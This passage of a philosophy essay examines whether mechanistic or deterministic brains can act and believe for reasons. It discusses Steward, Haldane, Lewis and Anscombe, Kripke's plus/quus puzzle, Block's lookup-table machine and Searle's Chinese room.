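The main objection to any view of this kind is that undetermined actions look like accidents. Suppose we could repeatedly rewind the world to the moment before the man climbed. If he sometimes walked away, despite wanting his hat and having no reason not to climb, that would look like a malfunction rather than freedom. Steward replies that the future can be open even if he is not at all likely to walk away. He can still settle when to start, which hand to use and whether to pause on the third rung. Chance alone would not give him this power, since he has to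 settle these things himself. She thinks a whole animal can organise what happens in its parts.

Steward and Malcolm would therefore disagree about a brain whose laws were probabilistic. Steward's argument does not apply to such a brain, but Gary Watson, whom *Tropism and Equivocation* quotes, thought that a probabilistic mechanical explanation would threaten purposive explanation as much as a deterministic one.

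Views like hers belong to a tradition that treats the agent, and not only events inside the agent, as a cause. Roderick Chisholm held that the person causes a free action and that past events do not determine it. Goldman observed that Chisholm left the phrase for this kind of causing undefined, as a primitive. Williamson's own account combines physical indeterminism with something like agent causation. Critics often complain that it is mysterious how an agent could cause anything except through events in the agent's body.

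Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell tried to remove the mystery in *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022). They list eight features of a system that can be a cause in its own right:

- it keeps itself going by using energy;
- it persists through time;
- it is active without prompting;
- it works as an integrated whole;
- its smallest parts do not fully determine what happens next;
- different physical states can realise the same higher-level state;
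- its history has shaped it;
- things can go well or badly for it.

All of these come in degrees. A homing torpedo has few of them, but a cat has them all if Potter and Mitchell are right about physics. Only the requirement about the smallest parts directly rules out determinism. Potter and Mitchell include it because they think that if low-level physics fixed every outcome, the organisation of the whole would have nothing left to determine. This is close to Kim's reason for excluding mental causes, so the reply about difference-makers applies here too. How a cat's brain is organised could make a difference to where the cat puts its paw even if physics fixed every step.

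In *Beyond Mechanism* (2025), Potter and Mitchell argue that neuroscientists who can switch a behaviour on by stimulating certain cells have not fully explained it. They have found what triggers the behaviour, but not why those cells are connected to it. If stimulating a few cells made the man climb, we would still want to know how he came to have cells that make him climb a ladder when he loses his hat. Part of the answer is that he once learned what ladders are for. This is a good reply to Malcolm, and it does not depend on indeterminism, since a deterministic brain can also learn.

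### Whether a determined animal can settle anything

Compatibilists, who think that agency and determinism can both be real, can reply that "settle" has two meanings. Earlier facts can settle a matter by fixing how it will turn out, and a person can settle it by doing what decides it. If determinism is true, the distant past fixed that the man would climb, but it did so through his seeing the hat, wanting it and looking for a ladder. If he had not cared about the hat, he would have stayed on the ground. Steward holds that a person can settle a matter in the second sense only if it was not already settled in the first. That requirement seems less plausible if we count the man's perceptions, wants and thoughts among the causes that move his body than if we imagine him as a bystander watching the past move it.

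In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), List argues that an agent's future can be open even if physics is deterministic, because whether the agent could do otherwise is a question about their psychology, not about particles. One complete psychological state might correspond to two physical states, P1 and P2. Under the laws of physics, P1 leads to the person climbing and P2 leads to the person staying on the ground. The person's psychological state is then compatible with both futures, although each physical state allows only one.

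This position is consistent and may describe people correctly. But the man is actually in P1 or in P2, and Steward requires the matter to be open in the world itself, not just under one description. Openness of List's kind is also too common to explain what is special about agents. A tossed coin, described simply as a tossed coin, may land heads or tails even if its exact spin and speed determine the result, and nobody thinks that the coin settles how it will land.

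Watching a cat is also an odd way to disprove a theory in physics. Steward could reply that we are more certain that cats act than that determinism is true, and physicists have not established determinism. But the two claims conflict only if acting requires an open future. Our evidence that a cat is stalking a bird is that it crouches, waits, and changes direction when the bird hops, and none of this is evidence about whether the future is open. John Martin Fischer similarly argues that we should not have to stop regarding one another as responsible if physicists announced tomorrow that determinism was true. Steward would have to conclude from that announcement that no cat had ever stalked a bird, while most people would think they had learned something about how cats stalk birds.

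## An adding machine and belief for reasons

A simple mechanical adding machine has one wheel for units and another for tens, each numbered from 0 to 9. Pressing 7 turns the units wheel seven places, and pressing 5 turns it five more. As this wheel passes from 9 to 0, a peg on it pushes the tens wheel forward one place, and the machine prints 12. The wheels and the peg completely explain why it printed 12, and 12 is also the right answer.

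A bookkeeper who adds 7 and 5 gets 12 too. If her brain is a deterministic mechanism, its earlier state and the light from the page caused her answer. But we also think she believes the total is 12 because the figures add up to 12. Malcolm argued that if people's actions have complete neural causes, people don't act for reasons. Other writers have made a similar argument about reasons for belief, and some add that mechanism therefore undermines itself, because if it were true, nobody could believe it for a good reason.

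It is hard to say what the bookkeeper has that the machine lacks, because both their answers depend on the figures. The machine prints 13 if someone presses 6 instead of 5. But the bookkeeper can do much more with her answer. If the invoice says 11, she suspects a mistake, counts again and corrects whichever figure is wrong. She can infer that a box for a dozen eggs will be full. She also knows what the figures stand for, while the machine's wheels turn the same way whether someone is adding eggs or pressing keys to pass the time. None of these abilities obviously requires an undetermined brain.

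### Sound chemistry and sound logic

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave the best-known modern version of the self-refutation argument in an essay about his own death. Haldane (1927), in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, writes that he has lost consciousness from blows, fever and anaesthetics, so he knows that consciousness depends on his brain. But if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. They "may be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically", so he would have no reason to believe that his brain was made of atoms. To avoid "sawing away the branch on which I am sitting", he concludes that matter does not wholly condition the mind.

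Haldane was right that chemistry does not make a belief logically sound, but his conclusion does not follow. The turning of an adding machine's wheels does not make 12 the correct answer either, yet someone who has checked the machine against a hundred known sums has good reason to trust it. Trust should depend on whether the physical process generally gives correct answers, and a determined process can do so.

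Haldane came to agree, and he retracted the argument in a 1954 article called "I Repent an Error". He was already a materialist by 1940, though he said this did not mean he thought he was a machine. In *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023), the philosopher Victor Reppert, who is sympathetic to the original argument, reports that Haldane retracted it because computers follow the laws of logic as well as the laws of physics, and a brain could do the same.

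Karl Popper accepted that computers refute Haldane's wording but thought he could repair the argument. *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* (1977) is a dialogue between a physicalist and an interactionist, who believes that mind and body act on each other. The interactionist points out that people designed computers to follow logic, and needed a lot of logic to do it. The physicalist replies that natural selection and schooling have shaped brains in a similar way. The interactionist asks what a brain or computer falls short of when it makes a logical mistake. Popper thought it must be an abstract standard of validity, which is neither a physical thing nor a state of anyone's mind. The physicalist suggests that a valid inference is just a useful one. But "1 = 1" can be validly inferred from the most useful theory in science, and it is of no use to anyone.

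That refutes the idea that validity is usefulness. Popper went further and concluded that materialism may be true but cannot be supported by rational argument. This may be a problem for someone who says that only physical things exist, but mechanism is a thesis about organisms and is compatible with abstract standards. A mechanist can believe in numbers and valid inferences and still hold that the bookkeeper's nerve cells explain every movement of her pen.

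### Lewis, Anscombe and two kinds of "because"

In *Miracles* (1947), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis attacked naturalism, the view that nothing exists except nature. He relied on the rule that no thought is valid "if it can be fully explained as the result of irrational causes" (quoted in Smilde 2011, *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles*). According to naturalism, every thought has such an explanation, so Lewis concluded that naturalism would be a proof that there are no proofs.

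The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at a debating society in Oxford in February 1948. Like him, she rejected naturalism, but she thought his argument against it was bad. One of her objections was that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. We distrust what a man says in a delirium because we have found that delirium often produces false beliefs. Nerve cells are non-rational, since a cell does not reason well or badly, but that is no evidence that they generally mislead us. She also asked what Lewis could mean by doubting whether reasoning is valid, when we learn what "valid" means by telling good arguments from bad ones.

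Her main objection concerned the phrase "fully explained". Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, describe the problem as a failure to distinguish types of full explanation. A physiologist may fully explain what caused the bookkeeper to write 12 without saying whether 12 is right, and we need arithmetic to know what justifies the bookkeeper's answer.

Smilde found that Lewis accepted the criticisms of "irrational" and "valid" in a note published with Anscombe's paper. For the 1960 edition, Lewis replaced ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013), a blog post, describes how he took up her main objection by distinguishing two senses of "because". In Lewis's example, "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives the cause of his illness, while "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up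 yet" gives our grounds for thinking he is ill. Lewis then asked what grounds have to do with whether a belief actually occurs. If earlier physical events were enough to produce the belief, the grounds seem to have played no part in producing it.

Lewis had a point. Suppose two jurors have heard strong fingerprint evidence and both believe the defendant is guilty. The evidence convinced one of them, but the other believes it only because he dislikes the defendant's tattoos. Both can recite the evidence, and it would justify either juror's belief. If we only separate causes from justifications, we can't say what is wrong with the second juror. So anyone who uses Anscombe's distinction to show that causes and grounds never compete is assuming that grounds need not be among the causes of a belief, which Lewis doubted. In 1981 Anscombe wrote that nobody yet had an answer to Lewis's question.

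The best answer is the one Davidson gave about action, that a person's reasons can be among the causes of what he does. The first juror would have changed his mind if the fingerprints had belonged to the defendant's brother, and the second would not. Two deterministic brains can differ in this way. Dependence on the evidence is not quite enough, because photographs of the crime scene might upset a juror so much that he would believe anything the prosecutor said. We also expect a reasonable juror to give the fingerprints less weight if he learns that the laboratory mixed up its samples, and more if a second laboratory confirms them. To explain fully what it is to believe for a reason, we would have to specify exactly which patterns of response are enough. We would also have to explain how a brain state can be about fingerprints at all, and Lewis thought nothing in nature, as naturalists describe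 it, could be about anything else. But neither problem is a reason to think the juror's brain must be undetermined.

### What nobody can say and what is not so

The oldest version of the argument is about debate, and comes from Epicurus, a Greek philosopher who died in 270 BC. He believed that everything consists of atoms, but rejected the determinism of the earlier atomist Democritus. One of his surviving sayings is that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because he must admit that the denial also happens by necessity.

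Sedley's *Epicurus' Refutation of Determinism* (1983) translates a longer version from damaged papyri found at Herculaneum. In it, Epicurus says that when the determinist argues, he gives himself credit for reasoning correctly and blames his opponent for reasoning badly. If the determinist replies that necessity made him argue, Epicurus answers that he is still claiming credit for this new argument, and so on for as long as he continues. Sedley explains that Epicurus sees a conflict between the determinist's theory and his behaviour, not a contradiction within the theory.

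The conflict is less serious than Epicurus thought. As Sedley points out, a determinist can consistently try to change what other people do, because his advice is one of the causes that will affect them. When a teacher tells a pupil that she forgot to carry the one, he expects this to change how she does the next sum. He can also say that she reasoned badly, meaning that her method gives wrong answers, without implying that she could have reasoned well in exactly the same state. Epicurus also complained that a determinist who leaves our behaviour as it is is only using the word "necessity" for what we call our own agency. Many determinists would accept that agency is real and that they have only learned something about its causes.

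Malcolm's version depends on his conclusion that if neurophysiology is complete, nobody has intentions. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, he draws two paradoxes from this. First, to assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, so if mechanism is true, nobody can assert that it is. Second, to assert something for a reason is also to act intentionally, so if mechanism is true, nobody can have rational grounds for asserting it. Malcolm compares this with a man who says "I am unconscious", which he cannot truly say of himself, though his wife can say it of him. But nobody can consistently assert mechanism unless he holds that it is true only of other people.

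Malcolm admits that these paradoxes do not show that mechanism is false. "Nobody is speaking" is false whenever anyone says it aloud, but it was true for most of the Earth's history. In the same way, "mechanism is true and someone asserts it" could be a contradiction even if mechanism is true. The second paradox also leaves the truth of mechanism open. Suppose a drug in the water supply made everyone incapable of weighing evidence. Nobody could then have good grounds for believing that this had happened, even though it had.

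Malcolm's premises lead directly to the falsity of mechanism. If mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything, but people do assert things, so mechanism is false. On these premises, a woman who says that it is raining refutes mechanism just as well as a philosopher who says that mechanism is true. Mechanism therefore no longer appears to refute itself, and the argument depends on whether neural causes exclude intentions. If that part of the ladder argument fails, both paradoxes fail with it.

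### The vitalist and the dead chemist

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered arguments of this kind with a parody. Vitalists believed that a body is alive only if it contains a vital spirit. Suppose a chemist denies that vital spirits exist, and a vitalist replies that the chemist has refuted himself, because without a vital spirit he would be dead and unable to argue. The vitalist wrongly relies on his own theory of life, since the chemist thinks that people are alive without a vital spirit. Malcolm similarly relies on his own theory of what it takes to assert something, which his opponent may not share.

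The Churchlands wanted to defend eliminative materialism, which holds that beliefs and desires do not exist, just as vital spirits do not. For this purpose the parody assumes too much. Biologists can explain growth, reproduction and metabolism without a vital spirit, so we know what the chemist means when he says he is alive. Someone who denies that beliefs exist has to explain what it is to assert something, or to have evidence for it, if nobody believes anything. Neuroscience might one day explain this, but critics of the Churchlands doubt that it could, and the parody gives no reason to think they are wrong.

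The parody works better for a mechanist who accepts that people have beliefs and thinks these are brain states. Her position is like that of the chemist, who never denied that people are alive. But she assumes that a brain state can be a belief, which Malcolm also denied. So the vitalist case shows that Malcolm's paradoxes don't refute her on her own terms, but it doesn't show that she is right.

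### Responsible belief and reliable brains

Recent defenders of the argument have tried to avoid relying on Malcolm's view of intentions. In *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018), Robert Lockie holds that a belief is justified if the believer has met her obligations in forming it, for example by checking the evidence. But nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do. If determinism is true, he argues, nobody could have believed anything other than what she did, so nobody is ever justified in believing anything, including determinism.

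Yet the bookkeeper cannot make herself believe that 7 and 5 make 11, and this hardly makes her less justified in believing that they make 12. Lockie could say that her obligations concern what she does beforehand, such as whether she checks her work. A compatibilist will reply that she could have checked in the sense that matters, because she would have done so if she had noticed a reason to. Lockie's argument requires that she could have checked even with every earlier fact unchanged, and Steward's argument about action depends on the same disputed requirement. Many philosophers also deny that justification is a matter of responsibility. They think a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and a reliable process can be deterministic.

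*An Overlooked Argument for God and Against Naturalism*, an article in an online Christian newsletter, puts Lewis's case in numbered steps. If naturalism is true, blind physical processes cause all our beliefs, so we do not rationally infer any of them. But we have good reason to accept naturalism only if we can rationally infer it from evidence, so there can be no good reason to accept it. Even if every step were correct, naturalism might still be true. And the first inference assumes that a whole cannot do what none of its parts can. The adding machine is a counterexample, as the mantle clock was.

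Alvin Plantinga asks whether we could trust our brains if unguided evolution had produced them. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he argues that natural selection favours useful behaviour, and that false beliefs can lead to it. A man might want to stroke a tiger but believe that the best way to do it is to run away. If many of our beliefs could be like this, someone who accepts both evolution and naturalism has a reason to doubt all his beliefs, including those two.

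Paul's belief saves him from the tiger but would fail him elsewhere. If he thinks that running away is the way to stroke an animal, he will never stroke his dog. If he has a similar belief about food, he will starve. His errors would have to keep cancelling out for him to survive in new situations, and a brain that generally got things right would be a simpler way to survive. This reply is more convincing for beliefs about tigers and food than for beliefs about philosophy, which have rarely affected survival. A mechanist should probably accept that evolution alone gives her little reason to trust her judgement about mechanism, and point to the arguments and the neuroscience instead.

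Some writers also bring Gödel's theorem into the dispute. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, can express enough arithmetic and has rules that a machine could follow, then there is a true sentence of arithmetic that it cannot prove. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true, so she cannot be equivalent to any such system. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The usual objection is that she can see the sentence is true only if she knows that the system is consistent, and she may not know this about a system complicated enough to describe her own reasoning. If the argument were sound, it would show that no computer program could prove everything that human mathematicians can. It would not show that mathematicians are undetermined, because a deterministic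 process need not be one that a computer can carry out, and Penrose looked for a physical process of that kind in the brain. It also would not show that someone whose brain is determined cannot believe that 7 and 5 make 12 because of the figures, since the argument is about how much a mechanism could prove, not whether it could believe anything for a reason.

### Plus and quus

In the comments below *Haldane vs. Haldane*, Reppert says that truth is not a physical relation, and that logic has necessary connections while physics has none. It is necessarily true that 7 and 5 make 12, and the machine might have printed something else if its peg had snapped. But the bookkeeper might also have written something else if she had had a stroke. In both cases, a process that could have failed produced a necessarily true answer. It is harder to explain what makes the movement of the wheels a case of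 adding.

Saul Kripke discussed this question in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invented a function called "quus". If two numbers are both less than 57, their quum is the same as their sum. Otherwise it is 5. Now suppose that a cracked tooth makes a large adding machine print 5 when someone enters 68 and 57:

| Numbers entered | Machine prints | As addition | As quus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
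| 7 and 5 | 12 | right | right |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | right | right |
| 68 and 57 | 5 | wrong | right |

We would call this a broken adding machine, but someone might have wanted a machine for quus and cracked the tooth on purpose, in which case it is working perfectly. The physical description is the same in both cases and predicts the same 5. If the machine computes whatever function fits all its actual and possible outputs, it can never make a mistake. We could say instead that it computes the function that fits its outputs when it is working properly, but then we must already know what it is supposed to do, and in practice we ask the designer. Even a perfect machine raises a similar problem, because it has only so many wheels, and addition applies to numbers too large for any machine to hold. Haldane's retraction left out that his computers conform to logic only given an account of what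 they are meant to compute, which so far comes from people.

It does not follow that the bookkeeper must have something immaterial that settles what she means by "plus". James Ross drew roughly that conclusion in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), and Edward Feser defended the argument in 2013. They say that no physical process settles which function it carries out, but that a person who adds really is adding, so her thinking cannot be purely physical. Ross thought nobody could consistently deny that people really add, because the denial would itself use reasoning of a definite form.

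But Kripke raised his problem about people, and looking inside their minds does not solve it. Suppose the bookkeeper has never worked with a number as large as 57. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus. She may have told herself to count two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can ask what fixed the meaning of "count". A mental picture or a feeling of confidence does not fix it, and it is hard to see how the same picture in an immaterial soul could. Her tendency to answer 125 is not enough, because she may also tend to forget to carry when she is tired, and we don't say she then means a different function. If something does settle what she means, we still need an argument that it isn't physical.

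A mechanist can appeal to more than the present state of the bookkeeper's brain, including the lessons that trained her, the corrections she accepts and the other people who use the same words. Kripke suggested, in a view he attributed to Wittgenstein, that no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that she means addition. On this view, we say that she does when her answers agree with ours often enough for us to rely on her. Others think the missing standard is a function that parts of her brain acquired through selection or learning, without a designer. On either view, the bookkeeper can be a deterministic mechanism and still be wrong when she writes 11, but an exact copy of her brain with no past and no community might not mean addition.

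## The lookup table and the Chinese room

An adding machine that could also question invoices and explain its mistakes, as the bookkeeper can, would be harder to dismiss as mindless. Some philosophers think even this machine might understand nothing, because of how it worked inside.

### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave an early argument of this kind in *Monadology* (1714). He imagines a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor can walk into it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

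Leibniz's mill argument works only if a visitor who saw every part of a perceiving machine would recognise whatever explained its perception. But someone walking through an enlarged adding machine would see a peg push a wheel, and would not know that the machine was carrying a one until he learned which positions stood for which digits. A defender of Leibniz can reply that the visitor would then understand how the machine adds, whereas no explanation of a perceiving machine's parts would show him why it perceives. This reply is fairly persuasive about what toothache feels like, but less so about recognising a face, which we can partly explain by describing how parts store and compare information. Leibniz needs the argument to cover both, because he counts states we are not conscious of as perceptions.

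Leibniz also needs a reason to move from "nobody could explain it mechanically" to "no machine has it". Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds that reason in the *New Essays*, where Leibniz says that God would not create a world with completely inexplicable connections. A few lines before using this principle against thinking matter, Leibniz uses it against Newton, arguing that matter cannot naturally attract other matter because nobody could explain the attraction by small bodies pushing one another. He was wrong about gravity. As Duncan says, he might still be right about minds, but the example shows how hard it is to judge what can't be explained.

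Duncan finds a different argument in a letter Leibniz wrote in 1702. Leibniz defines perception as the expression of many things in a unity, by which he means something without parts. By this definition, a mirror or a brain may contain an accurate image but cannot perceive, because it has parts. This explains why Leibniz rejected materialism, but a materialist has no reason to accept the definition.

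Leibniz objects to mechanism, not to determinism. He calls simple substances "incorporeal automata" and holds that each of their states follows naturally from the one before. He thought each of us has something like an immaterial soul that is deterministic but has no parts.

### A table of every conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether a machine can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block thought that human judges were too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers a stricter standard, under which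 a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this standard but has no intelligence.

English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

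In another version, the programmers store the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each remark. If the judge asks whether Bertha likes tea, the reply might be "Only with milk". One branch then continues with "How much milk?", another with "Why not lemon?", and so on for everything the judge might type next. Nothing in this version is random, so the machine is deterministic.

Block estimates the size of the list from a figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

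(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The tree is smaller. If the judge and the machine take turns, the judge types 50 of the sentences, and only these multiply the branches, because the programmers write a single reply to each. That gives

(10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰.

With 10¹⁵ choices for each remark, the tree would have 10⁹⁰ branches by the judge's sixth remark, about seven minutes into the conversation. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰.

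Block says that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. A two-way radio also relays other people's wit, but the person at the other end hears the question before answering. Block's programmers never hear the judge, so the machine itself has the capacity to reply, even though it isn't intelligent. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

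Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. It lacks a kind of "richness" that intelligence requires, though Block admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is. The machine's having programmers is not the reason, since he says in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

The bookkeeper's case suggests part of an answer. If she discovers that she misread a 7 as a 1, she changes the total, her opinion of the invoice and the number of egg boxes she orders, because she worked them all out from the same belief. In the tree, the replies about these things are separate entries, so someone could replace one with nonsense without changing the others.

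Like the juror upset by photographs, the tree responds to evidence without believing anything for a reason, and it is a clearer example than the juror. It would give a sensible verdict on any evidence that anyone could type, but it never weighs the evidence, because the programmers weighed it all beforehand.

Block's argument rules out only one kind of mechanism. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He also accepts that engineers might build an intelligent machine by giving it general methods of learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents did much to produce it. His argument allows such a machine to be deterministic.

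Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This is plausible if we describe the behaviour as repeating what other people wrote, since that is different from answering a question. But we couldn't tell repeating from answering by reading the transcript. We would have to know how the machine produced the words, which is Block's point.

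### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Block argues that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is, so it doesn't matter if no such machine could actually exist. Similarly, if someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus without right angles is a counterexample even if nobody has ever drawn one.

Block also doubts that the machine is as impossible as it looks. Matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so that the tapes would fit in a space the size of a head. More practically, the programmers could restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, and aim only to match ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. A smaller tree with some of ELIZA's tricks might then be enough. Block accepts that such savings only delay the explosion in size, but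 thinks the delay might be long enough.

Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further remark multiplies the storage or searching required. Block answers that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He adds that some version of his lookup-table machine may qualify if the explosion only has to be postponed for long enough, and that people may not qualify if it has to be avoided altogether.

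Block's reply works against a definition of intelligence, but the size of the tree still matters when we judge actual machines. Nobody can store 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so a machine that talks sensibly for an hour on any topic the judge chooses must produce its replies some other way. Good conversation is therefore evidence that a machine's processing is richer than a table's, but it doesn't show how much richer.

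### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that no program is enough for understanding, however rich its processing. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program contained general information about what happens in restaurants, so when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, it could answer no, even though the story does not include this fact.

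Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and sees only squiggles. He uses a rule book in English to match the squiggles by shape and work out which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He becomes so skilled at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands.

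The argument has three steps:

1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle argues that a program handles symbols only by their shape, so it has "only a syntax but no semantics". If the rule book were Block's tree, Block would agree that the man understood nothing. Block himself mentions someone who knows only English and memorises replies in Chinese. But he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that the unintelligent ones he describes fail because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. Searle's conclusion would apply even to a system whose causal relations did mirror ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his wider target as functionalism,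 which defines mental states by their causal roles and not by the material that plays those roles.

### The system, the robot and the water pipes

One reply Searle discusses, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Searle adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that a stomach understands things, because at some level of description it processes information too.

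Searle's first answer proves less than he thinks. Suppose a woman who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program written as rules for changing strings of digits. She works through the rules in her head, and the strings she calls out beat a grandmaster. She would sincerely say that she can't play chess, but the process she is carrying out might still be playing chess. In the same way, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the process he is carrying out understands it. Searle is right, however, that anyone who says it does must give a reason. The quality of the answers isn't enough, since Block's tree could give the same ones.

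The robot reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it deals with hamburgers as well as the word "hamburger". Searle says its proponents already concede that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he handles come from the camera and others drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about hamburgers.

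This answer has the same weakness, because what the man inside learns may not decide what the robot understands. The concession is more important. If hamburgers regularly cause a certain symbol to appear in the robot, and that symbol regularly causes the robot to pick them up, we have some reason to say the symbol is about hamburgers. Some philosophers would also require the symbol to have acquired this role through a suitable history.

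In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. Searle replaces the computer with a man who turns valves on a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right Chinese answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Searle says that simulating the pattern of firing does not produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. The simulation leaves out what he thinks matters, the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

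Simulated rain doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated adding machine gives real sums, and a simulated chess player can beat real people. So we need to know whether understanding is more like rain or more like adding. Searle compares it to the production of milk, and thinks that what an adding machine prints counts as a sum only because people interpret it that way. He leaves it to empirical research to find which properties of nerve cells produce understanding, yet he is sure that water pipes lack them.

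### A machine that thinks

Despite these arguments, Searle thinks that machines can think, because human beings are machines and we think. He even says that "only a machine could think". He accepts that people might build a thinking machine by reproducing the relevant causal powers of the brain, perhaps with different chemistry. He also accepts that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because brains fit that description. He denies only that anything thinks solely because it runs a program. His argument doesn't depend on determinism, since the man in the room still would not learn Chinese if some of his rules told him to roll a die.

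One of Searle's remarks is hard to reconcile with this position. He says we would find it irresistible to attribute thoughts to a robot that behaved just like a person, but would stop if we could account for its behaviour without them. By that standard, Malcolm's complete neurophysiology would be a reason to stop attributing thoughts to people. Searle can avoid this conclusion by relying on his more specific reason for dismissing the robot, which is that it runs a program and the other causal powers of its material make no difference.

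### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

The Chinese symbols are about hamburgers for the people outside the room but not for the man inside. Searle says of computers generally that any intentionality they seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. In later work he distinguished three kinds of case:

- A woman's belief that it is raining has intrinsic intentionality. It is about the weather whatever anyone else makes of it.
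- The sentence "It is raining" in her diary has derived intentionality. It is about the weather because people use those words to say so.
- A lawn that someone calls thirsty has only as-if intentionality. It has no state that is about water, and we merely talk as if it did.

On Searle's view, a computer's printout has derived intentionality and McCarthy's thermostat has as-if beliefs at most. He insists on the distinction because he thinks psychology has to study a real difference between things that have minds and things that don't. If the difference depended on the observer, anyone could decide that hurricanes had minds and people did not.

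Dennett denies that there are any real intentional systems as opposed to as-if ones. He thinks there are only better and worse approximations to an ideal. His example is a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. As with the adding machine's cracked tooth, this is an error only because of what people want the machine for. He challenges his opponents to show how a more complicated case, such as a person's mistaken belief, differs in principle.

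Dennett supports this with a story about a robot. A woman who wants to see the year 2401 goes to sleep in a capsule inside a robot that she has designed to find energy and avoid danger until then. She can't foresee what will happen over four centuries, so the robot has to make its own plans. Searle would say that any meaning in these plans derives from her. But Dennett argues that natural selection designed us to preserve our genes in much the same way, so if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

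Dennett argues that human intentionality is derived, as a computer's is. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, notes that this strategy is surprising, since Dennett could instead have denied that a computer's intentionality is derived. Nanay also questions whether derived human intentionality is biologically plausible. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett fails to show that thoughts lack original, or intrinsic, intentionality.

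Their doubts seem justified if "derived" means what it means for the diary. The sentence in the diary gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts. Natural selection has no thoughts, so if it gave us our thoughts about the weather, those thoughts are not derived in Searle's sense. But if a process of design can produce thoughts that are not derived, then the fact that a woman designed the robot does not show that its plans get their meaning from hers. Searle's case against the robot therefore has to rest on the Chinese room, not on the fact that someone built the robot.

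### What the two cases imply about goals

Block and Searle do not attribute their machines' failure to think to a lack of goals, and giving the machines goals would not obviously help. Block argues that programmers could in principle extend his table from conversation to all of a robot's behaviour, because a creature's senses could distinguish only a finite number of situations in a finite time. Such a robot would look for food when its store was empty and find another way round when someone locked the door. Orseau and colleagues' method, which uses only behaviour, would probably classify the robot as an agent, although its internal mechanism would be the kind of table they call a device. If goal-directedness is only a pattern in behaviour, the robot is goal-directed but still does not think.

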